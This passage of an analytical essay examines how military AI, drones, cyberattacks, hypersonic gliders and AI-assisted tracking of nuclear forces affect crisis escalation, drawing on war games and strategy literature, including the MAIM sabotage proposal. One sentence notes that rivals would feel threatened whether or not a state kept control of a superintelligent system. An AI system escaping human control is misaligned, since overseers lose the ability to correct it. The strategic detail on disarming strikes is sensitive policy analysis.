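Horowitz takes the case against alarm seriously in a 2026 article. He writes that militaries want weapons that work, and a weapon with large safety flaws does not. Modern armed forces test their systems strictly, and leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. Many predictions of disaster assume that militaries and leaders will ignore these considerations. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the danger of losing control of very fast weapons gives commanders a reason to keep people involved.

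The Patriot shootings don't fit the reassuring view well, because the Army had Hawley's warning and had seen similar errors in its own tests, but still taught its crews to trust the system. A weapon can also pass its tests and then fail in an unfamiliar environment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025) lists this among the risks of AI-powered weapons, along with unanticipated escalation.

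Horowitz thinks both sides of the debate may be right at different times, depending on the gap between how well a technology works and how well people believe it works. He expects this gap to change in three stages.

| Stage | What people believe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The system is better than it really is | They act on its errors |
| Trust gap | The system is worse than it really is | They ignore help that could, for example, expose a false warning |
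| Calibration | Roughly the truth | Both dangers are at their lowest |

His example of the trust gap is Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns although better rifles were available. He adds that a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

Patriot's history fits the model quite well. After 1991 the Army overtrusted Patriot's automatic mode. After the second shooting, the Air Force trusted the batteries so little that it barred them from firing without outside authorization, despite their near-perfect record against missiles. Later the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's output. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that the Army still found errors like those of 2003 when it tested new Patriot software.

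That last detail suggests a problem with the third stage, since software changes and people who have learned how far to trust one version may be wrong about the next. Horowitz himself calls the model notional. Some technologies never go through a period of hype, and an early accident can turn an organisation against a useful system. He expects the greatest risk at an intermediate level of progress, when algorithms are impressive enough for armed forces to deploy but still unreliable. Slow progress would keep them in the laboratory, while very fast progress might remove some of their faults before they enter service.

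Experience with one's own system is not enough to prevent a flash war. Operators can learn how often their software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, but they cannot practise against the enemy's real software in peacetime. Two states might be at different stages of learning how far to trust their machines, so a careful one could face a rival that trusts its machines too much. Horowitz, as in his 2019 work with Scharre and Velez-Green, expects governments that doubt their second-strike forces or their own soldiers to take greater risks.

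### From a fast clash to a slower war

A flash war could be dangerous even if it did not reach nuclear weapons within seconds. Two groups of drones might destroy each other and a crewed ship in less than a minute. The governments would then have hours or days to decide what to do, much longer than a missile warning allows. But the loss of the ship would be real, so further checking would not end the alarm the way it did in June 1980 and September 1983.

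The leaders would have to find out whether the attack was deliberate. In August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake and set off an escalation that took weeks and involved no fast machines. A software error might be even harder to explain than a navigational one. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to convince an opponent that an incident involving software was an accident, and a deliberate attacker would have good reason to claim the same thing.

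The clash could also make later decisions more hurried. A government that had just lost a fleet in a minute might fear losing the rest of its forces before it could decide what to do. Horowitz warns that this fear could push nuclear states towards launch on warning, or towards giving commanders advance permission to fire. He also says that states already plan for losing a conventional war, so they would not necessarily take either step. They would be more likely to do so if the fighting had damaged systems that served both conventional and nuclear forces. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, also thinks the main problem is how effects like these change the chance of a great-power or nuclear war.

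Two proposals would help governments establish what had happened. Altmann and Sauer suggest that states fit weapons with secure recorders, which would log the data passing between a system and its operators for investigators to examine later. They meant this to help enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, but the records could also help show that an attack had been an error. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the two navies shared information and notified each other of movements. He thinks that agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and expects a new one to work best in peacetime.

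## Drones and cyberattacks

Many analysts expected drones and cyberattacks to make crises escalate. States have now used both in real crises, and researchers have tested people's reactions to them in war games and surveys, so there is more evidence about their effect on escalation than about military AI's.

### Why drones seemed dangerous

A government that sends a drone into danger risks only the machine, because the crew stays on the ground. Researchers have found American presidents, security officials and the public more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. This fits an older theory, which Van Evera also holds, that states start more conflicts when technology makes attacking easier.

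In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) accepted that governments might use drones more freely, but asked what happens after an opponent shoots one down. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have responded more strongly because the jet had a crew, but the jet was also its second loss in two months, so it may have been losing patience.

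### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg ran seven war games with 28 national security professionals to isolate the effect of the type of aircraft. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, which played planning staff at an American air headquarters. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

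All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

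Players who had lost a drone joked about it. One suggested sending Katunia a bill, and the same team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". Players were angrier after the crew's deaths, and an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But most of the discussion on both sides was about preventing the next attack without starting a war. The drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite an attack on a crewed aircraft, and one threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could weaken this restraint, especially in a state with few drones.

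The war games could not show whether players were reacting to the deaths or to the kind of aircraft, because the two always went together. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. Even in versions where the pilot survived, the officers chose harsher responses, on average, than they did for a drone.

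This is good evidence about American officers, though civilians usually make the final decision and no team faced a live opponent. It also leaves out the opponent's incentives. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that a state may be more willing to shoot down drones if it expects no retaliation. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to strikes half the time and the loss of a drone one time in ten. Using drones would then lead to fewer strikes unless at least five times as many aircraft were shot down. Nobody has measured these rates in real crises.

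### Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a $130 million US Navy surveillance drone. Relations were already tense because President Donald Trump had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

Trump's explanation supports this. He said "We had nobody in the drone," and that it would have made "a big, big difference" if there had been. The next day he tweeted that he had called off strikes on Iran with ten minutes to go. Lin-Greenberg cites the tweet as evidence that Trump thought the strikes would be a disproportionate response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States instead launched a cyberattack that American officials said had hurt Iran's ability to target oil tankers.

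The United States lost nothing by waiting, since having one drone shot down did not threaten its other forces. The president could stop the strikes late and choose another response the same week. Even so, little time remained when he stopped them, and the military had prepared an attack that would have killed people even though the drone had no crew.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a harder test because both states have nuclear weapons and used many drones.

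- **22 April.** Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.
- **7 May.** India fired missiles at what it described as militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft in the air battle that accompanied the strikes.
- **8 and 9 May.** Both sides sent drones across the border. Indian drones attacked Pakistani air defences, and Pakistani drones flew towards many places in northern and western India.
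- **10 May.** India struck Pakistani air bases with missiles, and Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon. Trump announced it and claimed credit for American mediation, but India said that the two armies had agreed it directly.

The fighting began with missiles and crewed aircraft, but drones may have widened it. They let each side keep attacking after the air battle without risking more pilots, and the attacks spread to places far from the original targets. Lin-Greenberg summarises a similar argument by the political scientist Jason Lyall about frozen conflicts. Lyall argues that using cheap drones alongside traditional forces makes it easier for a state to threaten punishment, which gives it more reason to break a stalemate. On the other hand, the two days of drone attacks may have replaced two days of air raids, which would probably have killed more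 people. The sequence of events fits both readings, and it does not show what either government would have done without drones.

The researcher Saima Afzal argues in Asia Times that AI had already sped up the fighting. She writes that Indian officials acknowledged using a targeting system that combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 20 years of intelligence, and that they put its accuracy at about 94 percent. If that means 94 percent of targets were correctly identified, a campaign against 300 targets would include about 18 mistakes. A single mistake near a nuclear-armed state's bases might look like an attack on its nuclear forces.

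But Afzal also credits restraint, private contacts and outside mediation with containing the escalation. India waited 15 days after the Pahalgam attack before firing. The governments then took roughly one large step a day, so faster targeting may have shortened the time between finding and hitting a target without setting the pace of the crisis.

### Why cyberattacks seemed dangerous

Cyberattacks first raised fears of escalation because a state that finds an intruder in its networks may not know whether the intruder is collecting information or preparing to disable something. Both begin with the same break-in. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a state might strike first because it mistook spying for preparations to attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, applies this to nuclear forces. A government that found spies in its nuclear command system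 during a war might conclude that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, even if the intrusion could not have done much harm.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies of real events, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. According to The Washington Post, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded from their own research that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". Their later study, *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), describes cyber operations as a way out of a crisis, because they let a government respond without using military force. The American response to Iran in June 2019 is an example.

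People also seem to judge a cyberattack less harshly than a physical attack that does the same damage. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider compared attacks that had the same effects but used different means. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that the public was less likely to support retaliation against a cyber operation than against a physical attack. The reason is unclear, since people's psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism are similar.

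This tolerance has limits. In another experiment, *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Americans supported answering a cyberattack in kind but became willing to go further as the economic damage and deaths increased. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nobody has seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) explains why the calm record might be a poor guide to future crises. Cyber operations relieve pressure in quiet times by giving leaders a non-lethal option, but in an acute crisis they are easier to misread, and each side's reaction can provoke a stronger one.

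### War games about nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied such a crisis in war games with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

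The teams differed only in two pieces of information, which the researchers assigned at random. Some had an exploit, a secret way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. Some had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own system. The researchers deliberately made both far more powerful than they are likely to be in reality.

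| Share of teams | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 percent of all teams did in the second. No team without an exploit used them. One player who argued for using them reported being "overruled and impeached". The 115 teams were spread over four conditions, so 21 percent is only a handful of teams, and the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

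In the first-strike calculation, an exploit lowers F, the harm to a side from striking first, because it may prevent retaliation. The players behaved much as the calculation predicts. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans that included attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on its command system, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks such as air strikes. More than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Players trusted the exploit and worried less about the vulnerability, even though the instructions described both in almost the same uncertain terms.

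The vulnerability made many players more cautious, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many theorists had predicted the opposite. They reasoned that the vulnerability gave the neighbour a reason to attack, so players would be more eager to strike before they lost the chance. Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said that it led to nuclear restraint.

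Some teams chose a more dangerous way to ensure that they could still retaliate. They planned to automate nuclear launches or authorise lower-level commanders to fire. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform the neighbour. The teams never played against each other. If this team had faced a typical team with an exploit, the opponent might have used it, believing that a covert cyberattack was one of the milder options, and triggered the nuclear retaliation it was trying to prevent. That would have been inadvertent escalation, and the automation or delegation would have removed the people most likely to stop it.

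### Speed on computer networks

Decision speed matters most in cyber conflict because a network attack, unlike a missile, arrives almost instantly. Once an attacker has access, most of the delay before the damage is the time someone takes to decide.

Preparing a cyberattack has usually taken much longer than carrying it out. An attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it and enter the right network unnoticed, which can take months. The attacker may then lose access when the network's owner repairs the flaw. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, whom Schneider and colleagues quote, point out that this tempts the attacker to use the access, and the military advantage it brings, before it is gone.

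By late 2026, AI agents could do much of the preparation for a cyberattack, which is its slowest stage, finding flaws and working out how to exploit them far faster than human specialists could. This could make attacking first either more or less tempting. An attacker who can quickly find another way in has less reason to use the current one before it closes. But defenders can use the same kind of agent to find and repair flaws, and if access lasts days instead of months, an attacker has less time to wait for diplomacy.

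The victim of a cyberattack still has to find out who broke in and why. A slow investigation is less dangerous here than in missile warning, because an intrusion does not usually require a quick response. A government can spend weeks investigating a data theft or a power cut, unless it believes the attack will soon prevent it from using its forces. This is why analysts worry much more about access to nuclear command systems than about other hacking.

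How much a single attack could disable depends on how the network is laid out. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that highly centralised command or data-processing sites make a network efficient but also create incentives for deliberate escalation. An attacker could cut off 20 missile bases by disabling one computer centre if all their orders came through it, but not if each base could also receive orders through several other centres. She also argues that networks that are complex or mix functions add to the risk of inadvertent escalation. In a 2026 interview on the podcast *Horns of a Dilemma*, she extended the concern to surveillance networks that increasingly depend on AI. An AI system that combines all of a state's warning data in one place could have the same vulnerability as the single computer centre.

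### The case that politics matters more

Sceptics' argument about technology and escalation extends beyond drones and cyberattacks. Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, concludes from three Cold War cases that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". In her account, leaders decide to escalate for political or strategic reasons and then look for the means.

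One of her cases is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* explains that NATO adopted the strategy when the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary, and that by the time NATO could have carried it out, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. This suggests that new weapons did not drive the strategy, because if they had, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved.

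South Asian Voices finds the same pattern in India and Pakistan. Pakistan began the Kargil conflict in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, but it used an old operational plan, and its political aims predated its nuclear weapons. In 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan without the advanced Rafale fighters that the Indian prime minister later said he wished it had had. But South Asian Voices argues that technology may matter more between these two countries than it did in the Cold War, because they are so close together and trust each other so little that even a small improvement on one side can make the other fear a first strike.

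Even if Talmadge is right, technology can still matter a great deal. If a war could not have happened without a certain weapon, controlling that weapon would have prevented the war, whatever the leaders wanted. The railways of 1914 were not sufficient to cause war, but they affected what leaders could do once the crisis had begun. Beliefs about technology can also shape the politics that precede a crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that hype can influence which weapons states test and field.

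Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that who has a technology matters more than what it does. He compares this to fire, which both bakers and arsonists use. He expects the United States and its allies to use new weapons to defend an international order that suits them, and Russia and China to use theirs to change it. In his view, the main danger is that a new technology persuades Russia or China that it could quickly seize a neighbour's territory, which could lead to a conventional war with the United States and then to nuclear use. As evidence about motives, Kroenig notes that the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 crises with nuclear-armed opponents during the Cold War.

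He also rejects the idea that a state which fears losing its nuclear weapons must use them first. A threatened government has many other options, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest and most damaging of them. In the war games, the teams with only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, which supports his view.

They fit his main claim less well. In the games run by Schneider and colleagues, the two states had equal forces and the politics were the same for every team. Only the cyber access changed, and the share of teams using nuclear weapons rose from zero to 21 percent. Lin-Greenberg kept the dispute the same and changed only the aircraft, and the recommendation changed from diplomacy to air strikes. Both experiments show that the technology mattered, but they didn't vary who held it, so they can't show whether the technology or its holder matters more.

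Kroenig also relies on a judgement about American intentions. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new advantage to attack Russia or China. Russian and Chinese leaders may find it easier to imagine, and a state deciding whether to strike first acts on its own estimate of the danger, whatever its rival intends.

### When software makes some of the choices

Talmadge's argument would partly survive automation. A government would still have to buy the system, decide what it may attack and switch it on, usually for political reasons. But it would make those decisions before the crisis, perhaps years before, without knowing what incident would trigger the system. Once the system was running, an error could start the next round of violence without any leader choosing it. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that greater speed and less human agency make crises depend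 more on chance and create new ways for nuclear weapons to be used unintentionally. Technology alone might then be enough to cause the first exchange of fire, though it would still rarely be enough to cause a whole war.

The restraint that followed drone losses would also depend on what the designers had foreseen. A rule to destroy any missile battery that fires on an American aircraft would apply equally to a Predator and a crewed MC-12. Designers could easily program the software to hold back when nobody had died, but they would find it harder to write rules for everything else the teams discussed, such as whether the wreckage was worth recovering, how Katunia would react and whether this was the first loss or the fifth.

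Kroenig's claim holds up better for the start of a crisis than for a fast clash within it. A government's aims would still determine whether it sent forces to a disputed border. But if opposing automated systems reacted to each other there, as in the flash-war argument, the software of a state that only wanted to defend itself could escalate as quickly as an aggressor's. The state's peaceful aims would matter again once its leaders could intervene.

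Automation could weaken his point about other options more than any of his other points. A threatened government can do something other than attack only if someone has time to think of an alternative and the authority to choose it. In June 2019 Trump had both, and the United States replied to Iran with a cyberattack that had not been part of the strike he cancelled. An automated system would have been limited to firing or holding fire unless its designers had included another option, such as a cyberattack.

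## Hypersonic missiles and the tracking of hidden arsenals

In the war games about nuclear command systems, the only teams that used nuclear weapons were those with a secret way to stop the other side from retaliating. Other technologies could give a state the same advantage. Its missiles might arrive before an opponent could react, or its sensors might find the launchers and submarines that the opponent expects to survive an attack. Better tracking gives a state more reason to strike first than hypersonic missiles do, though hypersonic missiles are the usual example of a weapon that leaves no time to think. Tracking is also where AI could help an attacker most.

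### How fast a glider flies

Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The fastest are boost-glide vehicles, which ride up on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile, separate from it, fall back into the upper atmosphere and glide unpowered to their targets. Supporters of hypersonic weapons have credited them with "unmatched speed" and near-invisibility.

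Tracy and Wright (2021) checked these claims with a computer model in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*. They compared the flights of a glider and a ballistic warhead over intercontinental distances, giving both the same weight and the same rocket. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an American test vehicle, using a lift-to-drag ratio that Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had estimated from its test flights.

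The air that holds a glider up also slows it down. One that starts gliding at 6 kilometres a second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 kilometres. A ballistic missile avoids most of this drag by flying through space, but its usual arc climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, which lengthens its path. In the model, the glider arrived slightly sooner than a ballistic missile on this arc, but later than one on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter.

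The model's figures imply that a glider would take roughly 26 minutes to reach a target 8,100 kilometres away. Submarine-launched missiles can leave leaders much less time to decide. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a flight time of 10 minutes for a submarine-launched missile travelling 2,000 kilometres on a depressed trajectory.

Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, is a good model for newer gliders, and noted that better designs would significantly change the results. Tracy worked for an advocacy group that opposes a hypersonic arms race, and Tracy and Wright point out that the Pentagon had budgets to defend. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) acknowledges that gliders may have some niche uses.

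### What remains worrying about gliders

Infrared satellites can detect a glider's launch. They can also follow most of its flight, because at full speed the air heats the glider to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius. But ground radar can't detect it until it is within a few hundred kilometres, because it flies low and the curve of the Earth hides it. At 4 kilometres a second, it would cover the last 500 kilometres in about two minutes.

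In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers checked the warning against both satellites and radar. With a glider, radar could confirm or reject a satellite's warning only at the very end of the flight. A government might therefore have nearly as much time to decide as it would with a ballistic missile, but have to wait much longer for an independent check.

A glider's target is also harder to predict than a ballistic missile's, because a glider can turn. Tracy and Wright calculate that even when a glider has become too slow and cool for newer American satellites to follow, it could still reach any point in an area about the size of Pennsylvania. That area is far larger earlier in the flight, so a glider aimed at a naval base could look like one aimed at missile silos.

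A hypersonic glider's heat and path do not reveal whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. Russia's Avangard glider carries a nuclear warhead, while the United States has designed its gliders for conventional ones. A government that detected a conventional glider might therefore fear a nuclear attack on its own missiles.

None of these problems comes from AI, but beliefs about hypersonic speed have already strengthened the case for automation. The 2019 proposal for an American Dead Hand cited hypersonic missiles among the threats a president might not have time to respond to.

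### Find, track, strike, confirm

To disarm a nuclear opponent, an attacker first has to find its weapons. Silos stay in one place, but submarines and mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, survive by hiding. The attacker also has to track them until its own weapons arrive. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, compared with about 80 square kilometres after five minutes.

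The attacker also has to strike everything at nearly the same moment, because the first explosions will warn the surviving forces. Finally, it has to confirm what it has destroyed. Suppose each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. Firing two at each of 200 silos takes 400 warheads and leaves about two silos intact. An attacker that could see the results of the first 200 shots would need only about 20 more to get the same result, but the crews in the surviving silos would probably launch their missiles before the second round arrived.

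*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's 2017 summary of research by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argues that this kind of attack has become much easier. States have protected their weapons by hardening them against explosions, concealing them and building many of them. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press put the chance in 2017 at about 90 percent. If one warhead were fired at each of 200 silos, the expected number destroyed would rise from about 18 to about 180.

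Lieber and Press also find that concealment has become less effective. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data faster. Smaller arsenals also leave an attacker fewer targets. They therefore warn that further nuclear cuts could be destabilising, especially as conventional weapons become able to destroy nuclear ones.

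They treat AI as one of several advances that add to the effect of better accuracy and sensing. Most of the improvement they describe came before the recent progress in AI, so AI did not create the incentive to strike first against vulnerable weapons, but it could make more weapons vulnerable.

### What AI could add to the search

American satellites, aircraft and intercepts already produce more data than analysts can study. In a March 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained how AI could use this data to find mobile launchers. China shows its launchers in public parades, so engineers could train software on their appearance, weight and speed. The software might shrink the area an attacker has to bombard by orders of magnitude. The sooner the attacker can act on a sighting, the less time the launcher has to move.

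Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-pitched sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine faint clues from sonar, from the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar images of wakes on the surface. Once a submarine was detected, underwater drones could follow it.

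Even very good tracking may not be enough, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The table assumes that an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each weapon, and that each attempt is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines and 50 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
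| 90% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

The chances of finding each submarine would not be independent. A breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine of the same design, and a good decoy might fool every search. No one could find out by rehearsing, because a full test would look like the start of a war.

The defender would also respond. It can cover roads with netting, move launchers at night or under cloud, and build decoys. Driving launchers twice as fast quadruples the area an attacker has to search or bombard. At sea, a navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. In a crisis, a state could attack the satellites tracking its launchers, though that would be a serious escalation.

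Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the sensors and drones that threaten missile submarines can also protect them. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. Winter-Levy adds that the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

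Pimpale is less confident that defenders can keep up. He thinks a disarming strike has been impossible because it would cost too much, not because physics rules it out, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment tenfold. The leading state could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit, which would stop the weapons its first strike had missed. A state with weaker AI would still pay the old price for each new silo or submarine.

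Pimpale's own figures support a cost reduction smaller than tenfold. At two American rocket companies, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales took another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some of this, because much of a satellite component's price covers design and testing. But even a cheap network would take years to build, and a rival could watch it being built.

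The case for submarines is therefore stronger than the case for silos or mobile launchers, at least while AI advances slowly enough for defenders to react. A sudden jump in capability could give an attacker a chance to strike before defenders adapted. But the attacking country's leader would still have to trust an untested system with the survival of the country, as Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani pointed out in the interview.

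### The fear of being disarmed

A state can react to a threat to its nuclear weapons long before the threat is real. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that automation might enable better counterforce but was more likely to "be seen to enable" it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Chinese strategists already feared that an American first strike could destroy all of China's nuclear forces. Johnson adds that a state may see a rival's conventional weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces even if the rival built them for defence.

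One response is to launch on warning. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would do a state 100 units of harm, and that waiting during a real attack would do it W units, the value it places on the weapons it would lose. If q is the chance that the alarm is real, launching looks better when q × W is greater than (1 − q) × 100, or when q is greater than 100/(100 + W).

If the government thinks most of its weapons would survive, W might be 10, and it would have to be 91 percent sure of an attack before launching. If it comes to believe that a rival's AI can find nearly all of them, W might rise to 150, and the threshold would fall to 40 percent. The alarm in the earlier crisis example had a 50 percent chance of being real. The government would wait in the first case and launch in the second, although the warning was the same and the rival's software might not work.

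*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Pimpale expects states that fear this kind of vulnerability to build more weapons and threaten one another's satellites.

States have alternatives to launch on warning. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and each submarine carries a sealed letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. Extra decoys and submarines also reduce the pressure to launch quickly, but they take time and money to build. A state that suddenly learned of a rival's breakthrough could change its alert procedures much sooner than it could build them.

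### Attacking an AI programme before it succeeds

A state that fears a rival's future strength could also launch a preventive attack on the rival's AI programme to stop the rival from becoming stronger. Similarly, some German leaders wanted war in 1914 because they expected Russia to become too strong to fight.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how this could happen. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They worry most about a state letting AI systems do AI research without people. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. The result could be superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which might invent ways to expose submarines or stop missiles. Rivals would feel threatened whether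 the state kept or lost control of such a system.

A rival could therefore decide to act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, so these cases are better evidence of the temptation to attack than of the likelihood of an attack.

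"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes to turn the temptation to sabotage a rival's AI projects into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would know that a bid for dominance through AI would provoke sabotage. It would begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a model or making its chips fail. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants would come next, followed by physical attacks and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, states would explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

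Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its programme, and it would lose about as much if it were sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. If a project costs 100 and success is worth 1,000, the project is worth attempting whenever its chance of success is above 10 percent, so sabotage would have to work at least nine times in ten to discourage it.

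Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can still help by slowing a rival, making it spend money on protection and revealing how determined it is. They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This second point is fair, since states can fear each other without such a doctrine. But they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make an attack based on a mistake easier to justify.

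Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI assists people, but a foreign spy might struggle to tell the two apart. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that this kind of uncertainty prevents MAIM from reaching a stable balance and makes miscalculation more likely.

Other critics prefer measures that do not depend on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to get better at withstanding a rival's advances, whichever side makes them first. The reasoning is similar to that behind missile submarines, because a state that can survive a rival's success has less reason to prevent it.

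In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider a preventive war over advanced AI unlikely. They think a state trying to keep a monopoly would be more likely to start such a war than a state trying to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, MAIM concentrates on the less likely attacker.

### Months to decide, then minutes

The time a government would have to respond depends on how quickly automated research produces a decisive advantage. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, thinks this could take days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Even days would be far longer than a missile warning allows. Over months, a government could check its intelligence, demand an inspection or negotiate, although it might also conclude that its chance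 to act was running out.

AI does more to raise the reward for starting a war than to speed up escalation, both when it helps a state track hidden arsenals and when it provokes a preventive attack. Its help with tracking adds to an advantage that accurate missiles and better sensors had already created. In a preventive attack, the rival's AI programme is the reason for attacking, though fear of a rival's nuclear programme once created the same temptation. Hypersonic gliders do little to change either reward, at least over intercontinental distances.

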